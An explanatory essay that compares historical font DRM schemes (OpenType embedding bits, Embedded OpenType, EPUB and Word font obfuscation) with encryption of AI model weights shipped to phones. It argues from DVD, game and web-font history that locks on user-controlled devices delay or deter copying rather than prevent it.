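# Font DRM as a model for protecting AI model weights on user devices

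## What are embedded fonts and on-device models, and whom is the lock meant to stop?

Digital rights management (DRM) refers to technical measures that try to limit what a recipient can do with a file. It is best known for its use on films and music, but typeface makers faced the same problem. A reader's computer needs the font file to draw text as its designer intended. Several font formats have therefore scrambled the letter shapes or attached restrictions to them, while leaving the reader's software able to undo the scrambling.

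AI developers now ship models to phones and laptops on similar terms. A model is a very large file of numbers that costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, and the device has to use those numbers to run it. Whether developers can learn anything from the history of font DRM depends on how similar the two cases are.

### Inside a font file

A font is a collection of glyphs, the drawn shapes that stand for characters. Characters and glyphs do not match one to one. An Arabic letter can take four shapes, for example, and many Latin fonts have a single joined shape for "fl". W3C's *Fonts for the Web* (2022), a list of requirements the web standards body drew up in 1996, defines font data as the data behind the glyphs, usually their outlines.

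In TrueType, a format that Apple developed and licensed to Microsoft, each outline is a chain of curves. Microsoft's *TrueType Fundamentals* specifies second-order Bézier curves, which need only three points apiece: two ends, P₀ and P₂, and a control point P₁ that pulls the line towards itself. Every point on the curve follows from

B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2t(1 − t)P₁ + t²P₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

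The font file stores the letter S as a short list of coordinates. Anyone with the list can draw the letter at any size, so a type foundry (the firm that designs and licenses the typeface) cares most about this part of the file. Much of the rest is supporting data. Safari Books Online's *General Overview of TrueType Tables* lists the tables that every TrueType font must have, including a map from characters to glyphs, the horizontal measurements and the font's names. OpenType, the successor format, uses the same container and, according to Microsoft's *OpenType Overview*, adds features such as coloured glyphs and letter shapes that vary continuously.

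The rendering engine is the software that reads the glyph data and draws the text. According to Apple's *Font Engine*, it scales the outline to the requested size, adjusts it to fit the pixel grid by following small instructions in the font (called hinting), and then fills in the pixels. Scaling and fitting are arithmetic on the outline's coordinates, so the engine needs those coordinates in plain form.

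If a document only names its font and the reader's computer doesn't have it, the software substitutes another and the line breaks shift. Early web authors guessed which fonts were commonly available, as W3C recalled when it announced its CSS Fonts 3 standard, or sent pictures of text instead. Sending the font with the document solves the problem. Bos's *CSS tutorial* contrasts PDF and ePUB documents, which carry their fonts inside a single file, with web pages, which link to a font file at its own address. People call both kinds embedded fonts, and both put the font on the reader's machine. An author can limit the exposure by sending a subset containing only the characters the document uses. Looking back on the mid-1990s, W3C notes a widespread belief that using fonts on the web amounted to open piracy.

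### Inside a model

A model's weights are the numbers it ends up with after training. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says they determine the model's output for a given input. The output also depends on the architecture, which fixes how the numbers combine. In a typical layer of a neural network, the software multiplies the incoming numbers by a grid of weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer.

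Most people use AI models through the cloud, where the weights stay on the developer's servers and the phone sends a question and receives an answer. An on-device model has its weights on the user's own phone or computer. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, gives the usual reasons for putting the model there: personal data stays on the device, answers don't require a trip to a server, and the feature works offline. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building an Android word-guessing game around a small language model, adds that the developer pays nothing per query because the user's phone does the computing.

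On-device models have grown. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini Nano, which ran on phones such as the Pixel 8 Pro in versions with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights. In June 2026 Apple announced two on-device models, with 3 billion and 20 billion weights. At half a byte per weight, the larger model would take up 10 gigabytes.

An inference engine does for the model what the rendering engine does for the font. According to Huang and colleagues, the file it opens holds the weights, the model's structure, the required form of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as a vocabulary. The engine reads the file, sets aside memory for intermediate results, and sends the arithmetic to the main processor or to an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or NPU that does it faster. Ordinarily, all the weights move from storage into working memory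 before the model can answer. Apple found that this took too much memory for its 20-billion-weight model. The full model stays in flash storage, a small part of the network selects the groups of weights a prompt needs, and the engine loads only those, between 1 and 4 billion weights at a time. This saves memory, but the phone must still load weights into working memory before it can use them.

Some developers publish their weights so that others can copy them. Other developers can lose a lot if their weights leak. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes a way to protect language models on phones, puts the cost of developing such a model in the millions of dollars and warns that a leak could also eliminate the developer's lead over competitors.

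### The two chains side by side

One example of a locked model comes from Core ML, Apple's software for running models inside apps. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* says developers can encrypt a model when they build the app. Packt's *Encrypting Core ML models*, part of a programming book from the time of iOS 14, describes what then happens on the phone: the app downloads a key, stores it, decrypts the model with it and loads the decrypted version into memory. A forum answer, Apple's *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, adds that the key is downloaded when the app loads the model. The table compares this sequence with the one for a protected font. Font formats differ a good deal in what they use as a key, so the font entry is approximate.

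| Link in the chain | Embedded font | On-device model |
|---|---|---|
| Protected file | Font file with scrambled glyph data | Model file with encrypted weights |
| Key | A number or rule that the reader's software already has, or finds with the document | A secret number that the app fetches from a server and keeps on the device |
| Unlocking program | The rendering engine or the application around it | The inference engine or the app around it |
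| Readable data in memory | Outlines and drawing instructions | Weights and model structure |
| Visible output | Text on the screen | An answer, a label or an image |

The two columns differ mainly in the last row. A line of text displays the glyphs themselves, which a patient person could trace from a large enough print, while a chatbot's answer displays none of the model's weights.

### What a key can and cannot do

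Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. Doctorow (2004), in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, starts with a crude cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places through the alphabet. The message looks like nonsense, but anyone who learns the method can read every message written that way. In modern ciphers, only the key has to be secret. The method can be public, which lets experts look for its flaws, and an eavesdropper who has the scrambled message still cannot read it without the key. The key is also short, so it is much easier to guard than a method that many people share.

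How much this helps depends on where the file is. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes trusted hardware, distinguishes data in transit across a network, data at rest in storage and data in use by a processor in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). For an on-device model, these are the download, the copy in the phone's flash storage and the copy in working memory while the phone generates a reply.

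Encrypting data in transit and at rest is routine, but protecting it during use is harder. An ordinary inference engine has to read a model's weights to multiply by them, just as a rendering engine needs an outline's coordinates to scale it. EDPS's *Confidential computing*, an explainer from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes the same problem in cloud services, where an intruder may read or change data while the service processes it in clear text. Some processors try to solve this in hardware with a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment.

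### Three attackers

A stranger might intercept the encrypted model on its way to the phone or get hold of a stored copy. He would have the file but not the key, so he couldn't read the model if the developer had used a sound cipher and kept the key away from the file.

Malicious software on someone else's phone is a more serious threat, because both the key and the readable weights are present on the phone at some point. But the phone's owner also wants the malware removed, and the maker of the operating system has already worked to stop one app from reading another's memory. Huang and colleagues therefore consider an attack on another user's running model a demanding assumption.

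They regard the same attack as practical when the attacker runs the app on his own device, set up for inspection. This is the attacker who matters for both font DRM and locked models. He controls the machine and can inspect or change its software, and perhaps its hardware. Phones restrict their owners, but *TZ-LLM* points out that owners can jailbreak them (remove the manufacturer's restrictions), and it treats users as untrusted for that reason. The person the developer is worried about then controls the operating system that shielded the model from malicious software.

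Doctorow explains the difficulty by comparing DRM with ordinary cryptography, which has three parties: a sender, a receiver and an attacker. DRM has only two, because "the attacker is also the recipient". If Alice sells Bob a film on a DVD and wants him to be able to watch it, she has to supply the scrambled film and a player that contains both the method and the key for unscrambling it. His follow-up, *DRM talk for HP research* (2005), notes that encryption protects a credit-card number on its way to an online shop but doesn't try to control what the shop does with it afterwards, which is the kind of control DRM attempts.

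Doctorow was campaigning against DRM, and he gives no measurements for his claim that such systems are broken within minutes or days and only rarely last months. The argument about who holds the key does not depend on those measurements. A stronger objection is that most owners have neither the skill nor the wish to inspect their phone's memory, and that the work can be hard even for specialists. Huang and colleagues call the theft of on-device models "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption and their own AI software. Doctorow's reply to the first part of the objection is that most owners never have to try, because one capable person can extract the file and everyone else can search for the copy. NTIA similarly observes that when developers release weights on purpose, people can go on sharing them after the original has disappeared from the site that hosted it. The same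 would presumably hold for leaked weights. Doctorow's reply does not address the difficulty that Huang and colleagues describe, since someone still has to carry out the first extraction.

### Four things "protect" can mean

A developer gives the owner of a device a file that the device must be able to use. How far can technical measures keep that owner from getting a copy that works outside the developer's control? People use "protect" for several different aims, and a lock that fails at one may do reasonably well at another.

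The most ambitious aim is to prevent all copying. It fails if even one person makes a copy that then circulates. W3C records that the people who planned web fonts in 1996 preferred mechanisms for "fair play" over "cast-iron protection against theft", which they thought would require strong encryption.

Delay is a more modest goal, and its value depends on how long the file stays worth stealing. A typeface can sell for decades, but Apple introduced the models behind Apple Intelligence in 2024 and released new generations in 2025 and 2026. A lock that held for one year would be worth very little to a foundry but might be worth quite a lot to a model developer.

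A lock can also make copying expensive. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to leave the owner or operator of a machine without an "economically or logically viable attack" on the data inside. It concedes that no security is absolute and that governments and some academics may weigh the cost differently. For a model, the natural comparison is between the cost of an attack and what a rival would otherwise spend to build or license something comparable. Here too, the comparison fails once a copy circulates, because only the first person has to pay for the attack.

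Finally, a developer can mark copying as forbidden, with a flag or a notice of what the licence allows. Browsers do something similar when they refuse, by default, to let one website use a font from another site's server. Kew wrote on a W3C mailing list that this rule might discourage casual misuse but does not override the font's licence. Doctorow dismisses such measures, comparing keeping an honest user honest to keeping a tall user tall. His dismissal seems too quick, because plenty of copying comes from people who never looked at the licence, and a company with a legal department has reasons to heed a notice that a teenager would ignore.

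## How do font formats guard the glyph data?

Software makers and standards bodies have used four main schemes to guard embedded fonts, all with public details. Embedding bits only record what the licence allows and leave the glyph data readable. Embedded OpenType, EPUB e-books and Microsoft's office documents can also scramble the font file.

### Embedding bits

Every OpenType font must contain a table named OS/2, which mostly holds measurements such as the design's weight and width. One of its fields, fsType, records what kinds of embedding the vendor permits. Microsoft's reference page for the table, *OS/2*, defines four levels of permission and two restrictions that a vendor can add to them.

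| Value | Name | What a program may do with the font |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Installable | Embed it, and install it permanently on the reader's machine |
| 2 | Restricted licence | Nothing, unless the owner gives explicit permission |
| 4 | Preview and print | Embed it and load it temporarily, in a document that nobody can edit |
| 8 | Editable | Embed it and load it temporarily, in a document that readers can edit and save |
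| 256 | No subsetting | Embed the whole font or none of it |
| 512 | Bitmap only | Embed ready-made pixel pictures of the letters, but no outlines |

The values add up. A font marked 260 (4 + 256) allows previewing and printing, but only if the document carries the complete font.

Setting this field changes nothing else in the file. The outlines stay unencrypted, so the scheme depends entirely on the programs that embed and open fonts. Microsoft forbids these programs to embed a font without a licence for it or to alter its flags when embedding it. They must also delete a temporarily loaded font when the reader closes the document. A program that ignores these rules will still draw the text. FreeType, an open-source library that many programs use to draw text, leaves it to the application to act on the restrictions. Its flags only "inform client applications" of them, according to freetype-py's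 *FT_FSTYPES*.

When a font's permission markings are unclear, the rules generally favour the less restrictive reading. A field left blank reads as zero, the least restrictive level. Early versions of the specification let a vendor set several levels at once and required programs to apply the least restrictive, so a font marked both "restricted" and "editable" allowed editing. Newer versions permit only one level per font, but Microsoft warns that some programs may still apply the least restrictive when they find two.

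The bitmap-only flag is unusual because a program that obeys it never sends the outlines. The reader instead gets bitmaps drawn for particular sizes, which don't scale well, and a font without bitmaps can't be embedded. The ban on subsetting has the side effect of exposing more of the font, since any reader who receives the font receives every character in it.

It was also unclear for years whether the flags applied to the web. The type designer John Hudson pointed out that the OpenType specification never defined "document embedding", and so created no clear expectation about fonts on web pages. In his account, that expectation came from Microsoft's own web format, Embedded OpenType, and from WEFT, the Microsoft tool that made files in it. (The flags have led to lawsuits as well.)

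### Embedded OpenType

Microsoft developed Embedded OpenType (EOT) so that licensees of a commercial font could use it on their web pages without giving every visitor the original file. It kept the format proprietary for about a decade. Microsoft and the font company Monotype submitted the public specification, *Embedded OpenType (EOT) File Format* (Nelson, 2008), to W3C.

An EOT file is an ordinary font with a header in front of it. The header repeats the font's name, the range of characters it covers and its embedding bits, so a browser can reject a font before unpacking it. The program that makes the file can remove characters the page doesn't need, compress what remains, and scramble the result. Flags in the header record which of these steps it took.

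Subsetting is the only one of the three measures that removes any glyph data, and it leaves the outlines of the remaining characters complete. The compression uses a Monotype method named MicroType Express, which is lossless, so decompressing the font restores the data exactly as it was before compression. Its main purpose is to shorten downloads, although software that doesn't support the method can't read the compressed font.

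The scrambling step uses an operation called exclusive or, usually written XOR. It compares two bytes bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. EOT combines every byte of the font data with the same fixed byte, which programmers write in base sixteen as 0x50 and which is 0101 0000 in binary. An uncompressed TrueType font begins with the four bytes 00 01 00 00. The second of these is 0000 0001 in binary, and comparing it with 0101 0000 gives 0101 0001, or 51. The whole sequence goes like this:

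| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the original font | 00 | 01 | 00 | 00 |
| After XOR with 50 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| After XOR with 50 again | 00 | 01 | 00 | 00 |

The second pass restores the font because XOR undoes itself. For any byte b and key k,

(b ⊕ k) ⊕ k = b.

The crude cipher that Doctorow used as an example, which shifts the alphabet by thirteen places, has the same property. Nelson describes the font data as "encrypted", but the key is the same in every EOT file and appears in the specification. Keeping the key secret would hardly have helped, since it is a single byte and can take only 256 values.

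The step does keep an operating system from recognizing the file as a font. Baron (2009), in *Downloadable font formats for the Web*, lists this first among the things EOT offered foundries, since people couldn't copy a font from a website straight into their fonts folder. They would need a conversion tool, and having to look for one might make them wonder whether they were allowed to copy the font. Baron observed that an ordinary OpenType font with eight extra bytes at the front would achieve the same thing. He worked on Firefox at Mozilla and opposed EOT, but his comparison seems right. If so, scrambling the remaining bytes adds very little.

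EOT's other restriction is the RootString, a list in the header of the web addresses whose pages may use the font. W3C's *For & against standardizing font embedding* (2008), a staff summary of the debate, explains it as a two-way binding. Ordinarily only the page refers to the font, but an EOT font also refers to the pages that may use it. The browser must compare the page's address with the list and refuse the font if nothing matches. A blank list lets any site use the font, and Nelson reserves it for fonts whose owners have given everyone that permission.

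The RootString is aimed more at other website owners than at the reader. Someone who copies a page's style sheet, perhaps because the site offers it for free reuse, might otherwise start using a commercial font without noticing. The RootString's list makes visitors to the new site see a different font unless the site's owner deliberately alters the font file.

The latest version of the format guards the list with a checksum, a number computed from the data and used to detect changes. The tool that makes the file adds up the bytes of the RootString, combines the total with a published constant and stores the result. The browser repeats the calculation, and if its result differs from the stored one, it should treat the font as "having been tampered with", according to Nelson, and not use it.

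That wording overstates the check, which catches some accidental errors but can't reliably detect deliberate edits. If a transmission error turns an a (97 in the standard character code) into a b (98), the sum goes up by one and no longer matches the stored figure, so the browser catches the error. If two letters are swapped, the sum stays the same and the browser misses the error. Anyone who edits the list on purpose can work out the new sum from the published formula and store that too. To detect deliberate changes, the check has to depend on something the editor doesn't have. With a digital signature, for instance, the foundry would sign the list with a private key, and browsers could check the signature but not forge one. The EOT header has a field for a signature, but Nelson marks it as reserved and tells toolmakers to leave it empty.

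W3C's staff concluded in 2008 that the licence data in an EOT file were almost as easy to falsify as those on a web page. They preferred to call the format a "digital rights expression", a machine-readable statement of who may do what. Thomas Phinney, Adobe's font specialist, supported EOT but took a similar view (Adobe, 2008). He accepted that EOT had been DRM while Microsoft kept the specification secret. Once it was published, nothing would physically stop people from converting a font, but they would find it hard not to notice that this was usually wrong. Phinney compared the barrier to a traffic signal, at which most people stop. This was a forecast, and he offered no figures on copying. Adobe had surveyed designers and font makers about which formats they wanted or would accept, not about copying. His post is therefore better evidence of what foundries would settle for than of how readers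 behaved.

### EPUB e-books

An EPUB book is a ZIP archive, so common software can open it and show the fonts inside as separate files. The International Digital Publishing Forum (IDPF), which maintained the format at the time, saw this as a problem because many font licences allow embedding only as an integral part of the book, and a separate font file looks free to take. Some vendors would allow embedding only if readers couldn't install the font directly and other books couldn't use it.

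Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe gave another reason on the EPUB working group's mailing list, in a message that Duga (2021) answered. PDF files and web pages usually contain subsets of fonts, which he considered useless to anyone else because they lack characters and layout information. EPUB did not provide for subsets, so a book would include the whole font.

IDPF's *Font Embedding for Open Container Format Files* describes a way to guard fonts in EPUB books. Every EPUB book must have a unique identifier, a string of text in its description file. The software that makes the book removes any spaces from this string and runs it through SHA-1, a hash function that turns text of any length into a 20-byte number. The same text always gives the same number. The software uses this number as a key and XORs it with the first 20 bytes of the font, then with the next 20, and so on for 52 rounds, which covers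 the first 1,040 bytes. It copies the rest of the font unchanged.

In a 100-kilobyte font file, 1,040 bytes is about one per cent. The scheme still works because a font file begins with a directory of where its tables are. A program that can't read the directory can't interpret the rest of the file, even though most of the outlines are unscrambled.

Deriving the key from the book's identifier ties the font to that book. If someone copies the scrambled font into another book, the reading software computes a different key from that book's identifier and gets nonsense. For the same reason, the software that makes the book must not write the key into the file that lists the scrambled fonts. But the identifier is in the book too, and every reading program has to be able to compute the key from it, so anyone else who has the book can do the same. Hash functions are designed to make it hard to get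 from the number back to the text, but that doesn't protect the font because the text is already in the book.

IDPF claimed only that the scheme was "a stumbling block for those who are unaware of the license details", not that it was encryption or secured fonts against infringement. The current standard, which W3C maintains, repeats the warning and adds that a determined user can also get the font from a reading program that has already restored it. Apple's *Font Obfuscation*, a help page for publishers who sell through Apple Books, nevertheless calls the scheme "a method of font encryption".

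W3C recommends, but doesn't require, that reading programs support EPUB's font-scrambling scheme. A program that doesn't support it will show the text in another typeface. Early versions of EPUB 3 didn't state whether to scramble a font before or after compressing it, so some books contain fonts that come out broken when software undoes the steps in the expected order.

The scheme is being phased out. W3C advises publishers to use it only if they have no other option, and recommends compressed web formats such as WOFF, which can also carry licence information. Duga, a Google engineer, saw no particular need for it in 2021 except to support older reading software and established production tools, but the group could hardly remove a feature that existing books relied on. W3C's *EPUB Reading Systems 3.4* (2026), a draft for the next version, marks it as outdated because NIST, the US standards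 agency, wants SHA-1 phased out by the end of 2030. The working group does not intend to support font obfuscation after that.

This reason is slightly strange, because cryptographers distrust SHA-1 on the grounds that people can construct two different inputs that give the same number, which has almost no bearing on a key that anyone can compute from the book. Koike (2026), requesting a design review for the new version, explains more directly that the group dropped the feature as part of a simplification and that earlier reviews had criticised it. W3C took comments on the new version until 19 October 2026. According to W3C's *We’re on a roll* (2026), existing books will still conform, so publishers won't have to change them.

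### Word and XPS documents

Microsoft uses a scheme similar to EPUB's for fonts in Word documents and in XPS, its fixed-page format for print-ready documents. Like EPUB files, these are ZIP archives. The key is a GUID, a 16-byte number that software generates as a label and that is very unlikely to occur twice. The program that saves the document XORs each of the font's first two 16-byte blocks with the GUID and leaves the rest unchanged.

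Those 32 bytes cover the font's header, the first entry in its directory and the name of the second. A comment in *Packaging\XpsFont.cs*, part of Microsoft's code for XPS, describes the GUID as a number for XORing the header.

The document contains the GUID, which is the key needed to unscramble the font. Word stores it in an attribute named fontKey. Microsoft's specification for web drawings, which use the same kind of font file, requires the file's name to consist of the GUID. According to Microsoft's notes on Word, the program also reads an unscrambled font if its fontKey is all zeros. This is consistent with the use of XOR, because XOR with zero leaves every byte unchanged.

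PowerPoint stores its embedded fonts in the EOT format with MicroType Express compression, which Word neither reads nor writes, according to Microsoft's *2.1.32 Part 1 Section 15.2.13, Font Part*.

Microsoft's *XpsFont.ObfuscateFontData(Byte[], Guid) Method*, a reference page for programmers, says that the function "does not provide encryption". The function is meant to discourage people from taking a licensed font out of the archive and installing it. The page offers it to developers who are "legally obligated" to obfuscate a font, which suggests that some do so chiefly because a contract requires it.

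### Where the key is and who has to cooperate

| Scheme | Part of the font scrambled | Length of the key | Where the key is | What happens if a program ignores the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding bits | None | No key | Nowhere | The font works, perhaps beyond its licence |
| EOT, XOR step | All of it | 1 byte | In the public standard | The font doesn't load |
| EOT, RootString | None | No key | Nowhere | The font works on any website |
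| EPUB | First 1,040 bytes | 20 bytes | Computed from the book's identifier | The text appears in another typeface |
| Word and XPS | First 32 bytes | 16 bytes | In the document or the font's file name | The text appears in another typeface |

The length of the key makes surprisingly little difference, because readers don't have to guess it. Anyone who opens a Word document already has the GUID, just as anyone who opens an e-book has its identifier. Someone without the key would have no hope of guessing 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which is as long as the keys of some ciphers that banks and governments rely on. The longer keys also vary from one document to the next, so a font copied into another document stops working until somebody restores it. EOT's fixed byte doesn't vary, which is partly why EOT needs the RootString.

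The last column of the table shows two different kinds of cooperation. A program has to unscramble a scrambled font before it can display it, and the makers of browsers and reading software have a reason to support this because their customers want pages to look right. Embedding bits and the RootString work only if a program refuses a font it could display, which gains the program's maker nothing except better relations with foundries. A scrambled EOT font can rely on both kinds of cooperation. A browser has to undo the XOR step to draw the text, but nothing in the file can force it to check the RootString.

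Some participants in the EOT debate wanted to keep the font on the vendor's machine instead of sending it with the document. Under the proposal that W3C summarised in 2008, only websites or documents with a valid digital key could have used the font. David Berlow of the Font Bureau, a foundry, thought the published EOT format protected too little and wanted vendors' servers to check the licences. W3C objected that readers couldn't have viewed such documents offline and that nobody had yet proposed a concrete technology. Even if a server had checked every request, the outlines would still have had to reach the reader's computer.

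## Why do font locks fail against a user who controls the machine?

Apart from the bitmap-only flag, every scheme for guarding fonts puts complete outlines on the reader's computer. Fonts are not special in this respect. The same thing happens to any protected file that a program on the user's machine has to read:

1. To do its job, the program must recover the readable data.
2. When it does so, the program, the key and the protected file are all on the user's machine.
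3. The user can inspect everything on that machine, including what a program holds in memory.
4. Therefore the user can obtain whatever the program obtains.

The conclusion is that extraction is possible, not that it is quick or that many people could do it. A defence can try to make one of the three premises false, or it can accept them all and make the work harder. The main defences for AI models divide like this:

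| Defence | Premise it attacks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | None | The key and the data are still on the machine, but they are harder to find |
| Running the model on the developer's server | 2 | The weights and the key never reach the user's machine |
| Trusted execution environment | 3 | The user can't inspect one part of his own machine |
| Computation on encrypted data | 1 | The program does its job without recovering the readable data |

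Fetching the key from a server, as Core ML apps do, doesn't keep it off the machine, because the key has to arrive before the app can use the model. From then on, the same argument applies.

Four Microsoft employees made a classic statement of this view while their company was investing heavily in DRM. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues (2002) assume that some users will always have any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, either because experts overcome the protection or because the work leaks before anyone applies it. They set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which normally stay among a few people. An on-device model is an industrial secret, but their argument still applies to it because the developer sends it to millions of phones.

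Computer companies had similarly warned the music industry that DRM was intrinsically impossible on a general-purpose computer, according to Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter in a textbook on security engineering. The music and film companies got DRM anyway, partly because they controlled the songs and films that people wanted to play.

### Would secret keys have helped?

The keys to font locks were in a public standard or in the document itself, so nobody had to inspect a running program to find them. The general argument doesn't depend on this weakness. A foundry could have asked for a modern cipher instead, with a secret key inside the browser. Someone who wanted the font would then have had to find either the key or the decrypted outlines in the browser. That might have taken an expert weeks instead of minutes, but all three premises would still have been true.

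Even this improvement was hard to make on the web. In a message that Phinney (2010) quotes on a W3C mailing list, Tab Atkins pointed out that encryption requires secrets, which fit badly with an open format, especially when the browsers are often open too. Anyone can read the code of an open-source browser, including any key its makers put there.

The designers of DVD copy protection did keep their keys secret. The film studios wouldn't release their best films on DVD without copy protection, so the industry added the Content Scramble System (CSS) at the last minute. Licensed players contained the keys, and the makers of software players had to obfuscate their code. According to Anderson, US export rules limited the cipher's keys to 40 bits, and its flawed design reduced their effective length to 16. That left an attacker about 65,000 possibilities to try, instead of about a trillion.

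A better cipher would have fixed that, but it would not have saved CSS. In September 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two other people worked out the method and the keys by studying a licensed player, according to The IT Law Wiki. Anderson thinks somebody was bound to do this eventually. The industry's secrecy was incompatible with open-source DVD software, so millions of Linux users could not play discs they had bought.

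Hollywood couldn't rely on the player makers either. DVDs also carried region codes, which were supposed to stop a disc bought in one part of the world from playing in another, and customers preferred players that let them switch this off. According to Anderson, every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market, which would please buyers without Hollywood singling it out.

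### One extraction can serve everyone

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first extraction of a protected file costs 50,000 dollars in skilled labour. Nobody would spend that to avoid paying 200 dollars for a licence. But if 1,000 people share the result, it works out at 50 dollars each. If the extraction costs F and n people use the copy, each person's share is

F / n,

plus the cost of passing on the file, which is close to nothing. With a licence at 200 dollars, copying becomes the cheaper option once more than 250 people share. A lock that is ten times as hard to break raises that number to 2,500, which is still not many for a popular file.

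People rarely split the cost of breaking a lock evenly, and the person who breaks it may not want to be paid. Anderson describes hobbyists who removed copy protection from early computer programs for sport and competed to publish the results as soon as possible after a launch.

A successful break can spread in two ways. First, other people can reuse the method. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak in this sense if it is "break-once, break everywhere". Their prime example was CSS, the DVD scrambling system, because once the code for unscrambling one DVD was public, it worked on the others. A system is strong if breaking one copy of the player doesn't help with breaking the next. Second, people can share the unlocked file itself, which even a strong system doesn't prevent. A developer with one valuable model therefore gains rather little from giving every phone a different key, since the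 weights are the same on every phone.

The size of n depends on how easily people can find and send copies. If people exchanged files only within isolated groups of ten friends, each group would have to carry out its own extraction, at 5,000 dollars per person in the invented example. Biddle and colleagues conclude that even weak DRM would be highly effective under those conditions, while even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies could reach everyone instantly. They placed real networks between these extremes and wanted someone to measure how fast files spread through them. In 2002 songs were easy to share, but downloading a film took persistence. A 100-kilobyte font would have been easy to share even then. A 10-gigabyte model would have been hard to share, but its size is much less of an obstacle today.

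### What a breakable lock can still do

A breakable lock can still be useful if it delays copying. Some evidence from computer games goes against Doctorow's talk, which claims that DRM systems last minutes or days and so leaves little room for the value of delay. The economist William Volckmann studied PC games that use the commercial protection system Denuvo, comparing those that pirates had cracked with similar games that remained uncracked. The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds* quotes his estimate that a very early crack costs a game about 20 per cent of its total revenue. If the protection lasts at least 12 weeks, the loss is close to zero. After that, according to heise online's *Games*, most games bring in so little that publishers could remove the protection at almost no cost.

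Part of the gap might come from differences between the games, because pirates don't choose games at random. The pattern still makes sense for a product that earns most of its money at launch, but it is less encouraging for typefaces.

Updates can also keep a system usable after it has been broken, as pay-television companies found in the 1990s. Each subscriber had a smartcard that supplied the keys for unscrambling programmes. Anderson recounts that pirates were selling copies of each new card within months of its release. Replacing every card cost several dollars per subscriber, so operators didn't want to do it more than once a year. In the meantime, they broadcast instructions that genuine cards handled correctly and forged ones did not. The main British satellite broadcaster was still losing 5 per cent of its revenue to pirate cards in mid-1995.

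This worked as well as it did because viewers kept needing new broadcasts, and a forged card that fails tonight can't show tomorrow's football match. A copied font or model keeps working without anything more from its maker.

A lock may also deter some copying by making it inconvenient. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, a study of copy protection on Sony-BMG music discs, Halderman and Felten (2006) accept that no such system could keep songs off file-sharing networks, where every commercially valuable song appeared immediately. They think the record companies were trying to slow down copying between friends, because someone who can't get a copy from a friend might buy the disc.

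Doctorow also tells of a friend who bought *Toy Story* on DVD and tried to copy it to videotape so that her children wouldn't ruin the disc. The copy protection spoiled the tape. He argues that the lock stopped only an honest customer, who would sooner or later learn to download films instead. The lock did stop her from making the copy, however, and her turning to downloads is only his prediction.

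Locks also do harm, mostly to honest customers. Sony-BMG's protection software made its customers' computers less secure, and the company recalled millions of discs. Biddle and colleagues argue that a seller would probably earn more from songs without DRM, because a song with DRM costs money and does less than the free copy. By the time they wrote, most publishers of mass-market software had come to a similar view and had stopped relying on technical protection.

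The DVD's lock, the Content Scramble System (CSS), failed within a few years, yet Anderson reports that by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales. Those sales aren't evidence that CSS prevented much copying. CSS may have mattered more because it persuaded the studios to release films on disc in the first place. The argument over web fonts was largely about whether foundries needed the same kind of persuasion.

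### The dispute over EOT

In 2007, Microsoft was preparing to publish its Embedded OpenType (EOT) format, and Phinney, then at Adobe, asked font vendors what they thought. Adobe's *Web fonts* (2007) includes some of their replies. One vendor called it crucial to restrict fonts to particular websites and expected EOT to "keep most people honest". Another thought EOT added needless complexity and DRM.

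The vendors had a strong bargaining position because most of their licences didn't allow customers to put an original font file on a web server. In 2008 Adobe argued that supporting plain font files would therefore give web designers little beyond free fonts and a handful of commercial ones. Phinney described the choice as one between 5 per cent of the world's fonts and 50 per cent. His comparison of EOT with a traffic signal was part of this argument. He needed a barrier that foundries would accept, and he thought a mild one would be enough.

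O'Callahan, who worked on Firefox at Mozilla, doubted that even a mild barrier was worth building. In *The Coming Battle Over Web Fonts* (2008), he described EOT as "trivial obfuscation" combined with a request to limit where the font could be used. He argued that small barriers might deter ordinary readers but not web authors, who put the fonts on websites and download new tools all the time. He also accused Microsoft of hypocrisy, since its own Silverlight software had been able to load plain font files. Chris Wilson of Microsoft replied that the newest version required fonts to be in a package, which O'Callahan considered a negligible improvement.

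In the comments, Richard Fink objected that even the smallest barrier can prevent widespread piracy. He wrote that plenty of products have failed because they asked customers to make a small adjustment, and that pirated products face the same difficulty. Wilson disagreed more about priorities, ranking a solution that kept foundries in business above simplicity for browser makers and convenience for web authors. O'Callahan answered that the foundries' belief in EOT wasn't evidence that it worked.

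Hickson (2008), who edited the HTML standard, opposed font DRM. He argued that browser makers should serve web developers and users, and that neither group gained anything from a font that worked in fewer places. He predicted that tools for removing the restrictions would appear within days.

Vladimir Levantovsky, speaking for Monotype, ITC and Linotype in a message that Rantalainen (2008) quotes and disputes, admitted that no scrambling method could guarantee protection. He had the more modest aim of keeping web fonts from working when someone dropped them into a computer's font folder. He was also willing to give up EOT's list of permitted websites if browsers would refuse to load fonts from other sites. He suggested using Monotype's compression method instead of scrambling.

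Levantovsky said Monotype's method produced files about 30 per cent smaller than those made with gzip, the usual method. John Daggett of Mozilla had found a smaller gain when he tried Microsoft's tool on a few fonts. In his example under O'Callahan's post, a 320-kilobyte font shrank to 150 kilobytes with gzip and to 130 with Monotype's method, which is about 13 per cent smaller.

Rantalainen asked why fonts deserved protection that images and style sheets did without. He also asked this under Adobe's post, where Phinney answered him. People can install a font in their operating system and use it everywhere, unlike an image on a web page. A good text font also takes weeks, months or years to make. But Phinney considered the question practical, not moral. Foundries were unwilling to license plain files, so somebody had to find terms they would accept.

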